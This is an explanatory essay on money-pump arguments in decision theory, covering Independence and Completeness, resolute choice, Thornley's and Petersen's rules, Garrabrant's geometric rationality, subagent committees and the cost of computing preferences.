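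On its own, the pump works only against someone whose preferences reverse outright. If the contestant still prefers the sure million to the gamble but is exactly indifferent between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, she has no reason to pay the host. Gustafsson solves this by reducing the sure prize slightly, say to $999,999. She still prefers it to the gamble, but an 11% chance of it is worse than an 11% chance of the full million, and so worse than the 10% chance of $5 million. Her preferences now reverse, and the pump works. This step uses Transitivity, and it needs Completeness to exclude people who have no ranking between the two chances.

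He also has a money pump for someone who makes only the two Allais choices and has no firm view about the 10/11 gamble. A coin toss will give her option 3 on heads and option 2 on tails. After the toss, an exploiter will offer, for $2, to swap option 3 for option 4 or option 2 for option 1. She would accept either swap. Before the toss, she can pay $1 to cancel these offers.

With or without the swaps, she has a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing. Their only effect is to cost her $2, so she pays $1 to avoid them, though she could have refused everything for free. This version is harder to resist because her comparison of the two arrangements before the toss doesn't depend on her attitude to risk. It still relies on Separability, because it assumes that after the toss she will ignore what she would have had if the coin had landed the other way.

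### Hammond's result

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved a general connection between Independence and two habits of choice. As *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 forum essay that argues against the axiom, puts his result, an agent with both habits must satisfy Independence. The first habit is following through on your plans, which decision theorists call dynamic consistency. The second is looking only forward, so that your choice at any point depends only on what is still possible. Decision theorists call this consequentialism, though it is not the ethical theory of that name.

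The contestant's case shows why. After a green spin, a contestant who looks only forward takes the million, because she prefers it to the gamble. If she also follows through on her plans, she must have planned before the spin to take the million. So before the spin she must have preferred an 11% chance of the million to an 11% chance of the gamble. The same reasoning applies to any pair of prizes and any probability, so her preferences must satisfy Independence.

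The essay stresses that having both habits is enough to make an agent satisfy Independence, but that an agent that follows through on its plans without looking only forward could violate Independence and never pay the host.

The essay originally claimed that an agent could also avoid the money pump through foresight, because an agent that predicts its later choices never makes a plan it will abandon. Thornley pointed out in the comments that foresight doesn't prevent money pumps in the usual sense, because the contestant foresees everything and still loses her dollar. The author accepted the correction and added a note to the essay, so the only way it now offers to avoid the pump is keeping to plans.

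### The case for sticking to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this idea as "resolute choice" in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute agent compares complete plans at the start, picks the one it likes best and carries it out without reconsidering. Before the spin, the resolute contestant compares three results.

| Way of choosing | What she gets |
|---|---|
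| Keep the dollar and take the cash if it comes | 11% chance of $1 million |
| Pay to cancel the offer | 10% chance of $5 million, less $1 |
| Keep the dollar and turn down the cash | 10% chance of $5 million |

She ranks the last one best and the first one worst. An agent that cannot stick to a plan has to settle for the middle one. If the purpose of the money-pump argument is to show people how to avoid needless losses, resolute choice serves that purpose while letting the contestant keep both of her preferences. People also often admire such steadfastness. If someone agreed to split a lottery ticket with a friend, people expect her to hand over half the winnings, even though she would be richer if she kept them all.

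The economist Mark Machina defended a related view in 1989. For someone who violates Independence, the value of one branch depends on what the other branches contain. So if we cut away the lost branches and ask what she prefers among the rest, we treat her as though she already satisfied the axiom. In Machina's view, she has borne the 89% risk of getting nothing, and that may affect what she wants now, much as a meal she has already eaten affects what she wants for supper.

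That comparison supports less than Machina needs. Gustafsson agrees that past events can change the value of present options, but says this doesn't show that options the agent passed up can do so. A meal leaves you full, but after a green spin the 89% chance of nothing has no remaining effect except the contestant's memory of it.

### What is she doing when she turns down the million?

A resolute contestant's plan is hardest to keep after a green spin, when the host offers her $1 million. If she refuses, as she planned, she has a 1 in 11 chance of going home with nothing. Gustafsson asks what she is thinking when she refuses, and he finds fault with every answer he considers.

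It seems irrational for her to turn down the million if she prefers it, because her preferences are supposed to cover everything she cares about, including any value she sees in sticking to plans. She might answer that the plan is still a means to her ends, because adopting it gave her better prospects than not adopting it. That was a good reason before the spin, but now she can get a million dollars by abandoning the plan, and she prefers that to keeping it.

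Perhaps making the plan changed what she wants, so that she now prefers the gamble. She has then conceded the argument, like a candidate who gives up circular preferences to escape the dean. Gustafsson adds that if she can change her preferences by adopting a plan, the decision tree should include that option. An exploiter could then attach a cost to the option high enough that she wouldn't take it, and she would face the original problem again.

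The same goes for the suggestion that a plan takes away her ability to do anything else. Odysseus could not steer towards the Sirens because his crew had tied him to the mast. If he had merely decided not to steer towards them, he would still have been able to. If the contestant can bind herself mentally, doing so is an extra option, and it may have a price. The host's offer to cancel the cash for $1 is a way for her to bind herself.

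The contestant might instead value steadfastness for its own sake. Her choice is then between "a gamble and a kept plan" and "a million and a broken plan". If outcomes include this difference, she need not be violating Independence. Gustafsson thinks this goal is irrational, since having adopted a plan is no reason to keep to it. Unlike the trader who made a promise, or the friend who shares her winnings, the contestant has nobody relying on her.

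Another way to be resolute is to follow the plan unless you prefer to depart from it. This doesn't help the contestant, who does prefer the million, but it will matter for Completeness.

### By which preferences should we judge her?

The philosopher Johanna Thoma argued in 2020 that the case against preferences like the contestant's mixes two standards. The first is that an agent should always pursue the prospect it most prefers at the time. By that standard, the contestant does nothing wrong by paying the $1, because paying gets her the best result she can expect, and she would do nothing wrong by taking the million after a green spin. The second is that an agent should do well as judged by the preferences it had at the start. By that standard, the $1 is a real loss, but she should also refuse the million, so she shouldn't reason backwards from the prediction that she will take it.

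Gustafsson sees no problem in holding the agent to both standards. The two never conflict for agents that satisfy expected utility theory. If her preferences force her to violate one of them after the spin, that is evidence against her preferences.

This answer works for anyone who already accepts both standards. But a resolute chooser accepts only the second, and a consistent defender of living in the present accepts only the first, so neither can be shown to break a rule they accept. Gustafsson's six objections have some force against the resolute chooser, but only because it seems odd to refuse a million dollars you want. The resolute contestant has lost nothing, so the money pump adds nothing to the case against her.

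### Can she care about the whole plan all along?

Thornley raised the dilemma about changing or overriding one's preferences against *On The Independence Axiom*. The author replied with an example from ergodicity economics, an approach developed by the physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators. The agent in this example tries to make its wealth grow as fast as possible over time, rather than maximise its average wealth across possible outcomes. According to the author, such an agent neither acts against its preferences nor changes them, because it always cared about the whole course of its wealth.

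The contestant could similarly say that after a green spin she still cares about the whole lottery, including the 89% that didn't happen, and so wants to keep the gamble. This avoids the dilemma, but she no longer prefers the million once the wheel has stopped, so she isn't the person the pump was aimed at. She evaluates her options partly by branches she can't reach, and the disagreement is about whether she may do so. The same question arose when the mother's coin landed heads, except that the contestant can't appeal to fairness.

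It is also unclear whether ergodicity economics illustrates resolute choice. One commenter pointed out that an expected utility maximiser also sticks to its plans. The essay gives no example in which the growth-seeking agent carries out its plan even though a fresh look at its remaining options would favour something else, and it needed one to show a difference.

Another commenter doubted that the agent violates Independence, because when bets multiply wealth, seeking the fastest growth leads to the same choices as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which satisfies the axiom. The author replied that the choices differ when gains add up instead of multiplying. The agent is then risk-neutral, so its ranking of two gambles can depend on what they are packaged with. The commenter answered that being risk-neutral about a bet that might lose you half your wealth is a bad way to grow your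 wealth.

### Are the Allais choices evidence against the axiom?

The essay also defends the Allais choices directly, but this defence is weaker. It argues that someone with a large safety net can reasonably take more risk with the rest. In Allais's example, the safety net is the 89% chance of a million that options 1 and 2 share, but people play safe when they have it and take the risk when it is removed. As a commenter noticed, the argument supports the opposite of the choices it is meant to defend.

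Its argument about Ellsberg's urns fails for a mathematical reason. Suppose an agent repeatedly bets a fraction f of its wealth at even odds on a colour that comes up with probability p. The essay gives its growth rate as

g(p) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

For a fixed f, the formula is a straight line in p, so averaging over all the possible urns gives the same growth rate as the average urn. The paper is therefore wrong to say that this curve bends downwards as p changes and that not knowing p lowers the average growth rate.

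Much of the essay's remaining evidence consists of other theories that weaken or drop Independence. Thornley objected that at least two of them, John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility and Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, were meant to describe how people choose, not how they should. He noted that Lara Buchak defends a version of Quiggin's theory as a norm. The author replied that it is significant that so many separate research programmes made the same change, whatever their purpose. But agreement among descriptive theories isn't significant, because they would also agree if people were all making the same mistake.

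Thornley's last correction concerned disappointment. Getting nothing after giving up a sure million may feel much worse than getting nothing from a long shot. If it does, these are different outcomes, and the Allais choices are compatible with Independence. The author complained that anyone can save the axiom this way, whatever people choose.

A commenter suggested testing this by giving the prize to a charity and never telling the chooser the outcome, so that disappointment couldn't explain the choices. Someone replied that they would still choose the sure million in the first pair and the long shot in the second, but would gamble in both pairs if the charity already had plenty of money. One person's reaction is weak evidence, and neither of the two knew of a study that had tried the test. But an experiment like this could help settle the disagreement about disappointment.

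### From A+ to B to A

Unlike the contestant, an agent that merely lacks a ranking between some options can stick to a plan without turning down anything it prefers.

Suppose a jobseeker is choosing between a job at a bank and one at a library, and cares about pay and free time. She thinks pay should get between 40% and 60% of the weight and free time the rest, but can't be more precise. She prefers one job to another only if it scores higher at both ends of that range. Call the bank job A, the same job with a signing bonus A+, and the library job B.

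| | Pay | Free time | Score if pay gets 60% | Score if pay gets 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ (bank with bonus) | 11 | 0 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| A (bank) | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B (library) | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

She prefers A+ to A, but she has no ranking between B and either version of the bank job. This differs from indifference, because if she were indifferent between A and B, the bonus would make her prefer A+ to B.

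She starts with A+, and a recruiter offers to swap it for B. She doesn't prefer either, so she may accept. The recruiter then offers to swap B for A. She has no ranking here either, so she may accept again. She now has A, the bank job without the bonus, although neither swap went against her preferences.

As with the apple and the orange, the recruiter can't count on this. But if it happens, she has gone wrong somewhere, because she knew about both offers and gave up the bonus for nothing. By Separability, accepting the second swap can't have been her mistake, because A+ was no longer available and she has no preference between B and A.

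### Thornley's rule

Thornley proposes a rule that would protect the jobseeker from the money pump. The rule forbids choosing an option that is worse than something she has already turned down. Once she has given up A+ for B, she may not take A, because A is worse than A+. She can either refuse the first swap and keep A+, or accept it and keep B, which isn't worse than A+, so she loses nothing either way.

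An important advantage of the rule over full resolute choice is that it never makes the agent act against a preference. To show this, Thornley assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that she knows all the offers in advance and that she can reason backwards. Under these assumptions, she won't move to a later choice if everything she could get there is worse than something she is giving up. So any later choice she reaches must have at least one result that is acceptable under the rule.

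Suppose the rule forbids some option O because it is worse than X, which she turned down, and leaves her with P, even though she prefers O to P. Since X is better than O, and O is better than P, X is also better than P. This would hold for every such P, so everything available would be worse than X. But then she wouldn't have moved to this choice.

Sami Petersen developed a formal version of this approach for whole plans in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Roughly, the agent starts with a plan such that it prefers no other available plan, and at each later choice it does only what continues such a plan. It therefore can't carry out a plan that was worse than another plan available at the start.

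If the agent's preferences satisfy Independence, it also never has to act against them. If it later preferred a different continuation, then by Independence, putting that continuation into the original plan would have produced a better plan, so the original plan would not have been the best one. The contestant's preferences violate Independence, and her best plan before the spin includes a choice she will not want to make after it.

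### Does the jobseeker have a reason to follow the rule?

Gustafsson replied to Thornley in a forum discussion that the rule isn't new, because it is what his book calls the Conservative Approach to resolute choice. He objects that when the recruiter offers A for B, the jobseeker has no reason at that point to rule out A. A is worse than A+, but A+ is no longer available, and A isn't worse than B. This objection doesn't depend on whether agents can remember what they turned down.

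Gustafsson added that the wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the rule, because the agent could also avoid them by completing her preferences. That is true, but since the rule also keeps her safe, the wish can't by itself justify completing her preferences either. A defender of Completeness therefore needs an independent objection to the rule, and Gustafsson's objection appeals to Separability.

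Gustafsson argues in his book that the Conservative Approach conflicts with Separability only if rationality requires following it, so that the jobseeker would be irrational to take A. If she follows it only out of habit, both A and B are permissible and she happens to pick B, just as someone might always take the left-hand one of two identical cups.

An agent can escape the predictive version of the money-pump argument just by having a habit of taking earlier plans or refused offers into account. If the habit reliably prevents the loss, a process that weeds out agents for losing money won't remove the agent, whether or not its rule can be justified philosophically. Gustafsson told Thornley that he didn't see why looking only forward should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. He may be right about how they ought to choose, but that doesn't tell us which habits their training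 will give them.

### Gustafsson's stronger pump for Completeness

Gustafsson's main argument for Completeness is meant to show that the jobseeker has to pay. He first asks which of the recruiter's two swaps it is irrational to accept. In a 2016 paper, he held that giving up A+ is irrational only if she then accepts A. He later rejected that view, because whether a choice is rational when she makes it shouldn't depend on what she actually does afterwards.

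In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he argues that if she made both swaps, the sequence would be irrational, so at least one of the choices in it would be too. By Separability, the second choice can't be irrational, so the first must be. Whether the first choice is irrational can't depend on what she does later, so giving up A+ for B is irrational even if she ends up keeping B. As a general precaution, an agent should not move to a further choice that could leave her with a worse version of what she can have now and could not leave her with anything better.

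This caution protects her from the recruiter but exposes her to a more elaborate scheme. She starts with job A. The recruiter makes four offers, one after another, and leaves as soon as she accepts one. If she refuses them all, she keeps A and pays nothing.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What precaution recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | B, less $1 | A | Either |
| Third | B | A, or B less $1 | Accept |
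| Second | A, less $2 | B, by accepting the third offer | Either |
| First | A, less $1 | A less $2, or B | Accept |

At the third offer, refusing might lead her to pay a dollar for B, which she could have now for free, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to B. So she would accept. At the first offer, refusing might lead her to pay $2 to keep A, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to A less $1. So she accepts and pays a dollar to keep the job she already had. Gustafsson shows that this reasoning doesn't require her to trust herself after an irrational choice.

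Thornley's rule defeats the scheme, because an agent who follows it won't pay $2 for A after refusing to pay $1 for it, or pay $1 for B after refusing to take it for free. If she knows that she follows the rule, she can safely turn down the first offer.

Gustafsson considers someone who is certain which option she would pick later, and replies that his argument for precaution makes no assumptions about what she expects. That is correct, but it makes the argument hard to accept, because the argument then implies that the jobseeker should pay a dollar to avoid a mistake she knows she won't make. He can insist that she could rationally choose differently later, but knowing that she won't is enough to make the precaution unnecessary. Similarly, people who know they won't spend the $20 in their pockets don't pay someone to look after it merely because spending it would be permissible.

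### Does she end up behaving as if her preferences were complete?

Some critics accept that Thornley's rule stops the pumps but argue that it brings Completeness back in another form. Once the jobseeker has turned down A+, the rule forbids her to take A, so she picks B if she then has to choose between A and B. An observer who sees only her choices might conclude that she prefers B to A.

Over a long career she will turn down many things, and each refusal can settle more of her later choices. Suppose the rule covers her whole life and, for every pair of options she can't rank, she has already turned down something better than one of the two. She then acts as if she had a complete ranking.

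That could take a very long time. The rule settles the choice between A and B but not the one between A+ and B, unless she also turns down something better than one of them. Its results also depend on which offers someone has already refused. A colleague with the same preferences who has turned down the library job with a bonus will avoid the plain library job and pick the bank, even though neither of them has changed her mind about how much pay matters.

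The critics have a better case when chance is involved. Suppose a coin toss decides which jobs the jobseeker can choose from. On heads, she can have the bank job with a bonus or the library job without one. On tails, she can have the bank job without a bonus or the library job with one. Whichever way the coin lands, she has no ranking of the two jobs on offer, assuming the library's bonus is also worth one point of pay.

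If she would pick the library on heads and the bank on tails, she will get no bonus either way. The opposite choices would give her the same chances of the two jobs, always with a bonus. Thornley's rule, as he states it, doesn't prevent this mistake, because when the coin lands tails she hasn't turned anything down. To avoid it, she has to consider what she would have done on heads, as an updateless agent would. Petersen's approach rules out the mistake because it compares whole plans before the toss.

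Three plans remain: always take the bank, always take the library, or always take the job with the bonus. Each is what she would do if she gave pay a definite weight. At 60% she would always take the bank, at 40% always the library, and at 50% whichever job has the bonus. No weight would make her choose the plan she had to rule out. By avoiding the loss, she ends up choosing like someone with complete preferences, at least for this one toss.

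Gustafsson would still say that the jobseeker's preferences are incomplete. He understands a preference as a disposition to rank two things if you compare them, much as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum. She has compared the bank with the library and still doesn't rank them, and has only picked one of three acceptable plans.

An observer can't predict from her preferences which of the three she will pick. If she meets an unconnected set of offers next year, she can choose as if pay mattered more or less to her than it does now, without having paid for anything she could have kept.

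## What if the agent is made of parts that must be treated fairly?

The jobseeker couldn't rank her two jobs because pay and free time favoured different ones. The difficulty gets worse when the competing concerns belong to two people. A couple or a company has to act as one buyer or seller, but its members may cooperate only if the joint choices give each of them a fair share. The money-pump argument assumes one chooser with one ranking of prospects. A group that ranks prospects partly by fairness can violate Independence even though every member satisfies all four axioms.

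### A couple and a coin

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of artificial agents, rejects Independence because of cases like a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. In the simplest version, each gives their preferred city a utility of 1 and the other city 0, and the couple ranks prospects by multiplying Alice's expected utility by Bob's.

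| Prospect | Alice | Bob | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Boston | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 25% Atlanta, 75% Boston | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 1 |

The couple is indifferent between the cities but would rather toss a coin than choose either outright. An expected utility maximiser can't have this preference, because a coin toss between two equally good prospects has the same expected utility as each of them.

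The last row shows the conflict with Independence. The couple prefers the coin flip to Atlanta, so by Independence it should also prefer a 50% chance of the coin flip (otherwise Boston) to a 50% chance of Atlanta (otherwise Boston). But the first option gives a 25% chance of Atlanta and scores 0.1875, while the second is a fair coin flip and scores 0.25.

Garrabrant calls this way of ranking prospects geometric rationality. In general, the score of a prospect is the product of the parts' expected utilities, each raised to the power of that part's weight, where the weights add up to 1. An agent with only one part is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. The rule is closely related to John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which maximises the product of the bargainers' gains over having no deal. If Bob multiplied all his utilities by ten, the product would rank prospects as before,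 whereas a sum would favour Boston more. But the product depends on where each person's utility scale has its zero, and the couple could disagree about that.

In Garrabrant's own version of the story, Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job in California, and the couple will move there if he gets it. Suppose Alice's utilities for Atlanta, Boston and California are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and Bob's are 0, 0.6 and 1. If there were no chance of the job, they would choose Boston, which scores 0.3, over Atlanta, which scores 0. With the 80% chance, the plan "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta" scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and "California if possible, otherwise Boston" scores 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46. They would now choose Atlanta, Alice's favourite, as the fallback, because Bob already has a large chance of getting what he wants most.

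These preferences have the same structure as the game-show contestant's, so the couple might be open to the same money pump, paying beforehand to stop itself from switching to Boston if the job falls through. Garrabrant's couple pays nothing because it follows the plan it chose when California was still possible, and so has no wish to switch after the bad news. Bob alone would still rather live in Boston, but the ranking in question is the couple's.

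### Diamond's kidney

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to rule out the couple's way of choosing. Suppose that a society and all its members satisfy expected utility theory, and that the society prefers one prospect to another whenever some member does and no member disagrees. Then, as Segal states in *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections*, the society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities, with every weight positive.

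Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that lotteries would then never make a society better off. Segal illustrates this with one kidney and two patients, each of whom has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. The total utility is 1 whether the doctor gives the kidney to either patient or tosses a coin for it (see the "Sum" column above). Yet many people think a doctor with two equally deserving patients should toss the coin.

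Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, trace the conflict to State Dominance, a condition which implies that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the world turns out. One patient gets the kidney whichever way the coin lands, so under this condition tossing it can't be better than choosing a patient directly. The usual reply is to count the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson instead explore the possibility that a 50% chance of a kidney is worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney. If a kidney were worth 1 and the chance were worth 0.6 to each of the two patients, the coin toss would score 1.2, and a planner who adds up the patients' values would prefer it. But the patients would then depart from expected utility theory.

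Even a slight concern for fair chances can conflict with Independence. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine 2010) gives the example of someone who likes getting $8 while another person gets $5 at least as much as both getting $7. A coin is then tossed. If it lands heads, she gets $1,000 and the other person gets nothing. If it lands tails, they get whichever of the first two outcomes she chose before the toss. She violates Independence if she now prefers $7 each on tails, to make up for the other person's bad luck on heads.

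Fudenberg and Levine also describe a kind of fairness that the product rule leaves out. Suppose one coin flip makes both partners happy or both miserable, while another makes exactly one of them happy. Each partner has a 50% chance of happiness with either coin, so both coins score 0.25. A couple that prefers the first coin because both partners get the same outcome needs a rule that considers more than each partner's expected utility.

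### When the loser asks for another flip

Suppose Alice and Bob toss the coin and it lands on Atlanta. Going to Atlanta scores 0 and a second flip would score 0.25, so Bob asks for one. Even if the second flip costs each of them 0.01, it scores 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.2401. A couple that looks only at what is still possible will pay for it, whichever partner lost. A myopic couple will pay again after every flip as long as someone keeps offering another.

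Foresight reduces the couple's losses but doesn't eliminate them. If the couple knows there will be ten offers, it will refuse the first nine, because it expects to take the tenth anyway and an earlier flip would be wasted. But it still pays one fee for a fair coin flip, even though it has already had one for free.

The mother with one treat and two children in Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) faces the same difficulty. If tossing a coin is better than simply giving the treat to Abbie, it seems she should toss again once Abbie has won.

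In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* (2025), Bradley and Stefánsson answer that a second toss would make the procedure unfair. Ben would get the treat if he won the first toss, or if he lost it and won the second, so his chance would be three-quarters and Abbie's a quarter. This assumes the mother would have accepted the result if Ben had won the first toss. If she would toss again whoever won, the chances stay equal, but the second toss adds nothing.

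Alice and Bob can use the same reasoning if they compare whole procedures at the start. Flipping once and keeping to the result scores 0.25. Flipping, paying and flipping again scores 0.2401. Flipping again only when Bob loses scores less than 0.1875 once the payment is included. The first procedure is best, and they pay nothing if they follow it.

This is resolute choice again, but unlike the contestant, Alice and Bob rely on each other to keep to the plan. Alice agreed to a flip she might lose because Bob did too, so refusing to honour the result would wrong her. Garrabrant thinks individual people can reasonably treat their own conflicting desires this way. That is harder to defend on grounds of fairness, because if someone who loves both hiking and music chooses music every weekend, it isn't obvious that anybody has been wronged.

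Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a harder case with a third possible recipient. In a version with the treat, Clara could have it whole, but if the mother tosses a coin between Abbie and Ben, the winner gets it with a crumb missing. The mother prefers the toss because it gives two children a chance rather than one child a certainty. But once Abbie has won, giving Clara the whole treat would do slightly more good. A mother who considered only the remaining outcomes would then switch to Clara and, if she foresaw this, wouldn't toss the coin.

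They reply that chances are valuable in themselves, and that switching to Clara would take away a benefit that both Abbie and Ben received from the toss. Ben would lose this benefit even though he has already lost the toss, because neither child ever had a real chance of the treat if the mother was always going to ignore the result.

Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, reach a similar conclusion about people who accept a bad result because the procedure was fair. Either past risks still matter to these people, or they will be tempted to change their minds. Trautmann and Wakker suspected that such reversals were common, but no one had yet looked for them directly.

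Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, studied this using a raffle with ten red and ten blue tickets. One household already held all the red tickets without having earned them, and participants divided the blue ones between that household and another. Most commonly, participants gave all the blue tickets to the second household, then divided them equally after learning that the winning ticket was blue. This gives the first household a 75% chance of winning overall.

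When participants could commit themselves in advance, roughly 40% strictly preferred to do so and roughly 30% strictly preferred to stay flexible, but those who tended to switch were more likely to want flexibility. Many participants who had to write a complete plan beforehand included the later division in it. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable preference for the simple rule of dividing equally whatever is still undecided. The second division was free, so the experiment doesn't show that participants would pay for it, but it does suggest that many people don't think of fairness as honouring the first draw.

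### An economy and a pizza

A group can violate Independence even when nobody in it cares about fairness. In a footnote to *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Salamon gives the example of an economy, which she credits to Garrabrant. A trader who cares a lot about some event may spend money preparing for it, and so have less influence if the event doesn't happen.

Suppose a town sells its last empty plot to the highest bidder. Fern and Mark have $100 each. Fern would bid $70 to make the plot a garden, and Mark would bid $60 to make it a car park, so the town gets a garden. Now suppose there is a chance of flooding, so Fern spends $50 on flood defences before the season starts and has only $50 left to bid. If the season turns out dry, Mark outbids her and the town gets a car park. The chance of a flood has changed the town's choice even though no flood came. This isn't unfair to Fern,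 because she spent the money that would have won her the plot on protection.

Salamon calls economies only a "maybe-example" of a stable alternative to expected utility maximisation. They get better at achieving things over time, but she doesn't know what would protect an economy from invaders, thieves or people who corrupt its central bank. She also doesn't know how an expected utility maximiser would stop new goals from taking over parts of its mind.

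The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* that a market of utility-maximising traders can be impossible to exploit even if it has no utility function of its own, because the trades it accepts depend on what each trader holds. He suggested modelling other systems with incomplete preferences as committees of utility-maximising subagents, each with a veto.

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell, he credits an argument by Nate Soares and illustrates it with two people sharing a pizza. David's utilities for mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are 1, 2 and 3, and John's are 2, 3 and 1. They swap one pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can't go from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though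 both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

David and John could each agree to give up a veto. Suppose that over a year they will have 10 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 30 chances, on other evenings, to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If they both give up their vetoes, David gains 20 units of utility from the first group of swaps and loses 30 from the second, so he won't agree. But they can draw lots at the start so that David gives up his veto with a probability of one-third. On average, 10 mushroom pizzas then become anchovy and 10 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, and David and John each expect to gain 10 units. If both end up giving up their vetoes, the pair has a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

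Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with preferences like these has an incentive to complete them. John and David were passing up a gain that both of them wanted, even though no one was exploiting them. Wentworth and Lorell offer the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several gaps in it. One is that John and David ignore the future when they decide on each swap but think carefully about it when they sign the contract.

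That gap matters because the benefit may come from planning rather than from having a complete ranking. If the contract is one of the plans available at the start, an agent that uses Petersen's approach can't prefer signing it to what it was already going to do. The pizza argument therefore works against committees that veto one swap at a time, but not against every agent with incomplete preferences. Negotiating also takes effort, and the members may care about how they reach a deal, so even a committee with something to gain may decide not to negotiate.

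### Why not sign one contract for everything?

The pizza contract suggests a general defence of expected utility theory. Sensible members of a group should negotiate once, agree on how much weight each of them gets, and from then on maximise the weighted sum of their utilities.

Suppose Alice and Bob have to choose a city and a house. Alice values getting the city she wants at 3 and the house she wants at 1. Bob values getting the city he wants at 1 and the house he wants at 3. If they toss a coin for each decision, each has an expected utility of 2. If they maximise the sum of their utilities, Alice chooses the city, Bob chooses the house and each gets 3. They would make the same deal if they maximised the product of their expected utilities and considered both decisions together, since 3 × 3 is more than 2 × 2.

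The two rules agree for a geometric reason. We can plot every possible plan as a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Because they can randomise between plans, the region of possible points has no dents. So through any point where neither partner can gain without the other losing, we can draw a straight line with no attainable point beyond it. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights, and the plan at that point maximises the sum of expected utilities with those weights.

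In the California story, the plan with Atlanta as the fallback maximises a sum that gives Alice 4/7 of the weight and Bob 3/7. With those weights, Atlanta also beats Boston after the job falls through. Someone who met the couple only then could describe them as ordinary expected utility maximisers. They violate Independence because their weights would have been different if there had never been a job in California.

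In the simple coin case, though, the weighted sum doesn't explain their choice. With equal weights, both cities and every lottery between them score 1, so a couple that maximises the sum has no reason to toss the coin or to honour the result. With unequal weights, the couple would always choose the city preferred by the partner with more weight.

A payment might settle the disagreement without a coin flip. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes two people dividing tokens. An equal split looks fair, but both can do better if Bob takes all the tokens and Alice gets a fair split of the money. Similarly, Bob could pay Alice to live in Boston, but Garrabrant's example assumes that the move is too big a decision for either partner to compensate the other efficiently.

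The contract also requires the partners to know each other's preferences. If the couple adds up the numbers they each report, Bob can multiply his by ten and get his way on both the city and the house. The partners may also disagree about the facts. *Why Not Subagents?* points out that if they expect different offers, there may be no terms both find attractive, although they might be able to bet on the disagreement instead.

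In 2025 Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a theory of "coalitional agency" based on these difficulties. On his view, an agent consists of parts that compete and cooperate, and those parts may have parts of their own. He imagines two parties who each want as much cake as possible and value each extra slice as much as the last. Maximising a weighted sum of their utilities either gives one party all the cake or ranks every division equally, in which case a tiny bribe could decide the outcome. They could toss a coin for control, but the loser would then have a strong reason to break the agreement.

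Ngo suggests that the parties should bargain over a procedure for making decisions instead of a fixed utility function. Each party should do best by following the procedure honestly, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice. They could also vote, give each party its own area of responsibility, or auction the right to carry out a plan. Such procedures can handle situations that nobody foresaw during the bargaining, whereas a party to a fixed contract may regret the agreed weights in such a situation. Ngo calls the theory a rough sketch and acknowledges that these procedures are hard to design and don't always give the whole agent clear beliefs and goals.

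One critic replied that the cake example isn't a problem for parties who value every slice equally. Before they know who will be easier to supply, both should agree to give all the cake to whichever of them turns out to be easier. Each then has an even chance of getting more than twice as much cake as in an equal split. Ngo accepted the point for ideal bargainers, but answered that each party would have a reason to exaggerate how hard it was to supply, and that whichever party got no cake would want to leave.

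## What if the agent cannot work out what it prefers?

An agent can have clear goals and still be unable to tell which of many complicated options serves them best, because working it out would take too long. The money-pump argument excludes this problem by assuming that the agent can rank any two prospects, sees everything that follows from what it knows, and can search the whole decision tree without using any time or effort.

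The money pumps involve only a few options. The Upfront Money Pump, for example, has three contracts and three comparisons, which the candidate could work out on paper. But the axioms cover every prospect the agent could face, and the number of prospects can grow very quickly.

### Two to the power n

Suppose a shopper has a list of products and buys or leaves each one. Two products give four possible baskets, and each further product doubles the number, so n products give 2^n baskets. The table shows how long a computer would take to check them all at a billion baskets a second.

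| Products | Possible baskets | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 50 | about 1.1 quadrillion | 13 days |
| 60 | about 1.2 quintillion | 37 years |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

With a computer a thousand times faster, the shopper could add only ten products to the list without waiting longer.

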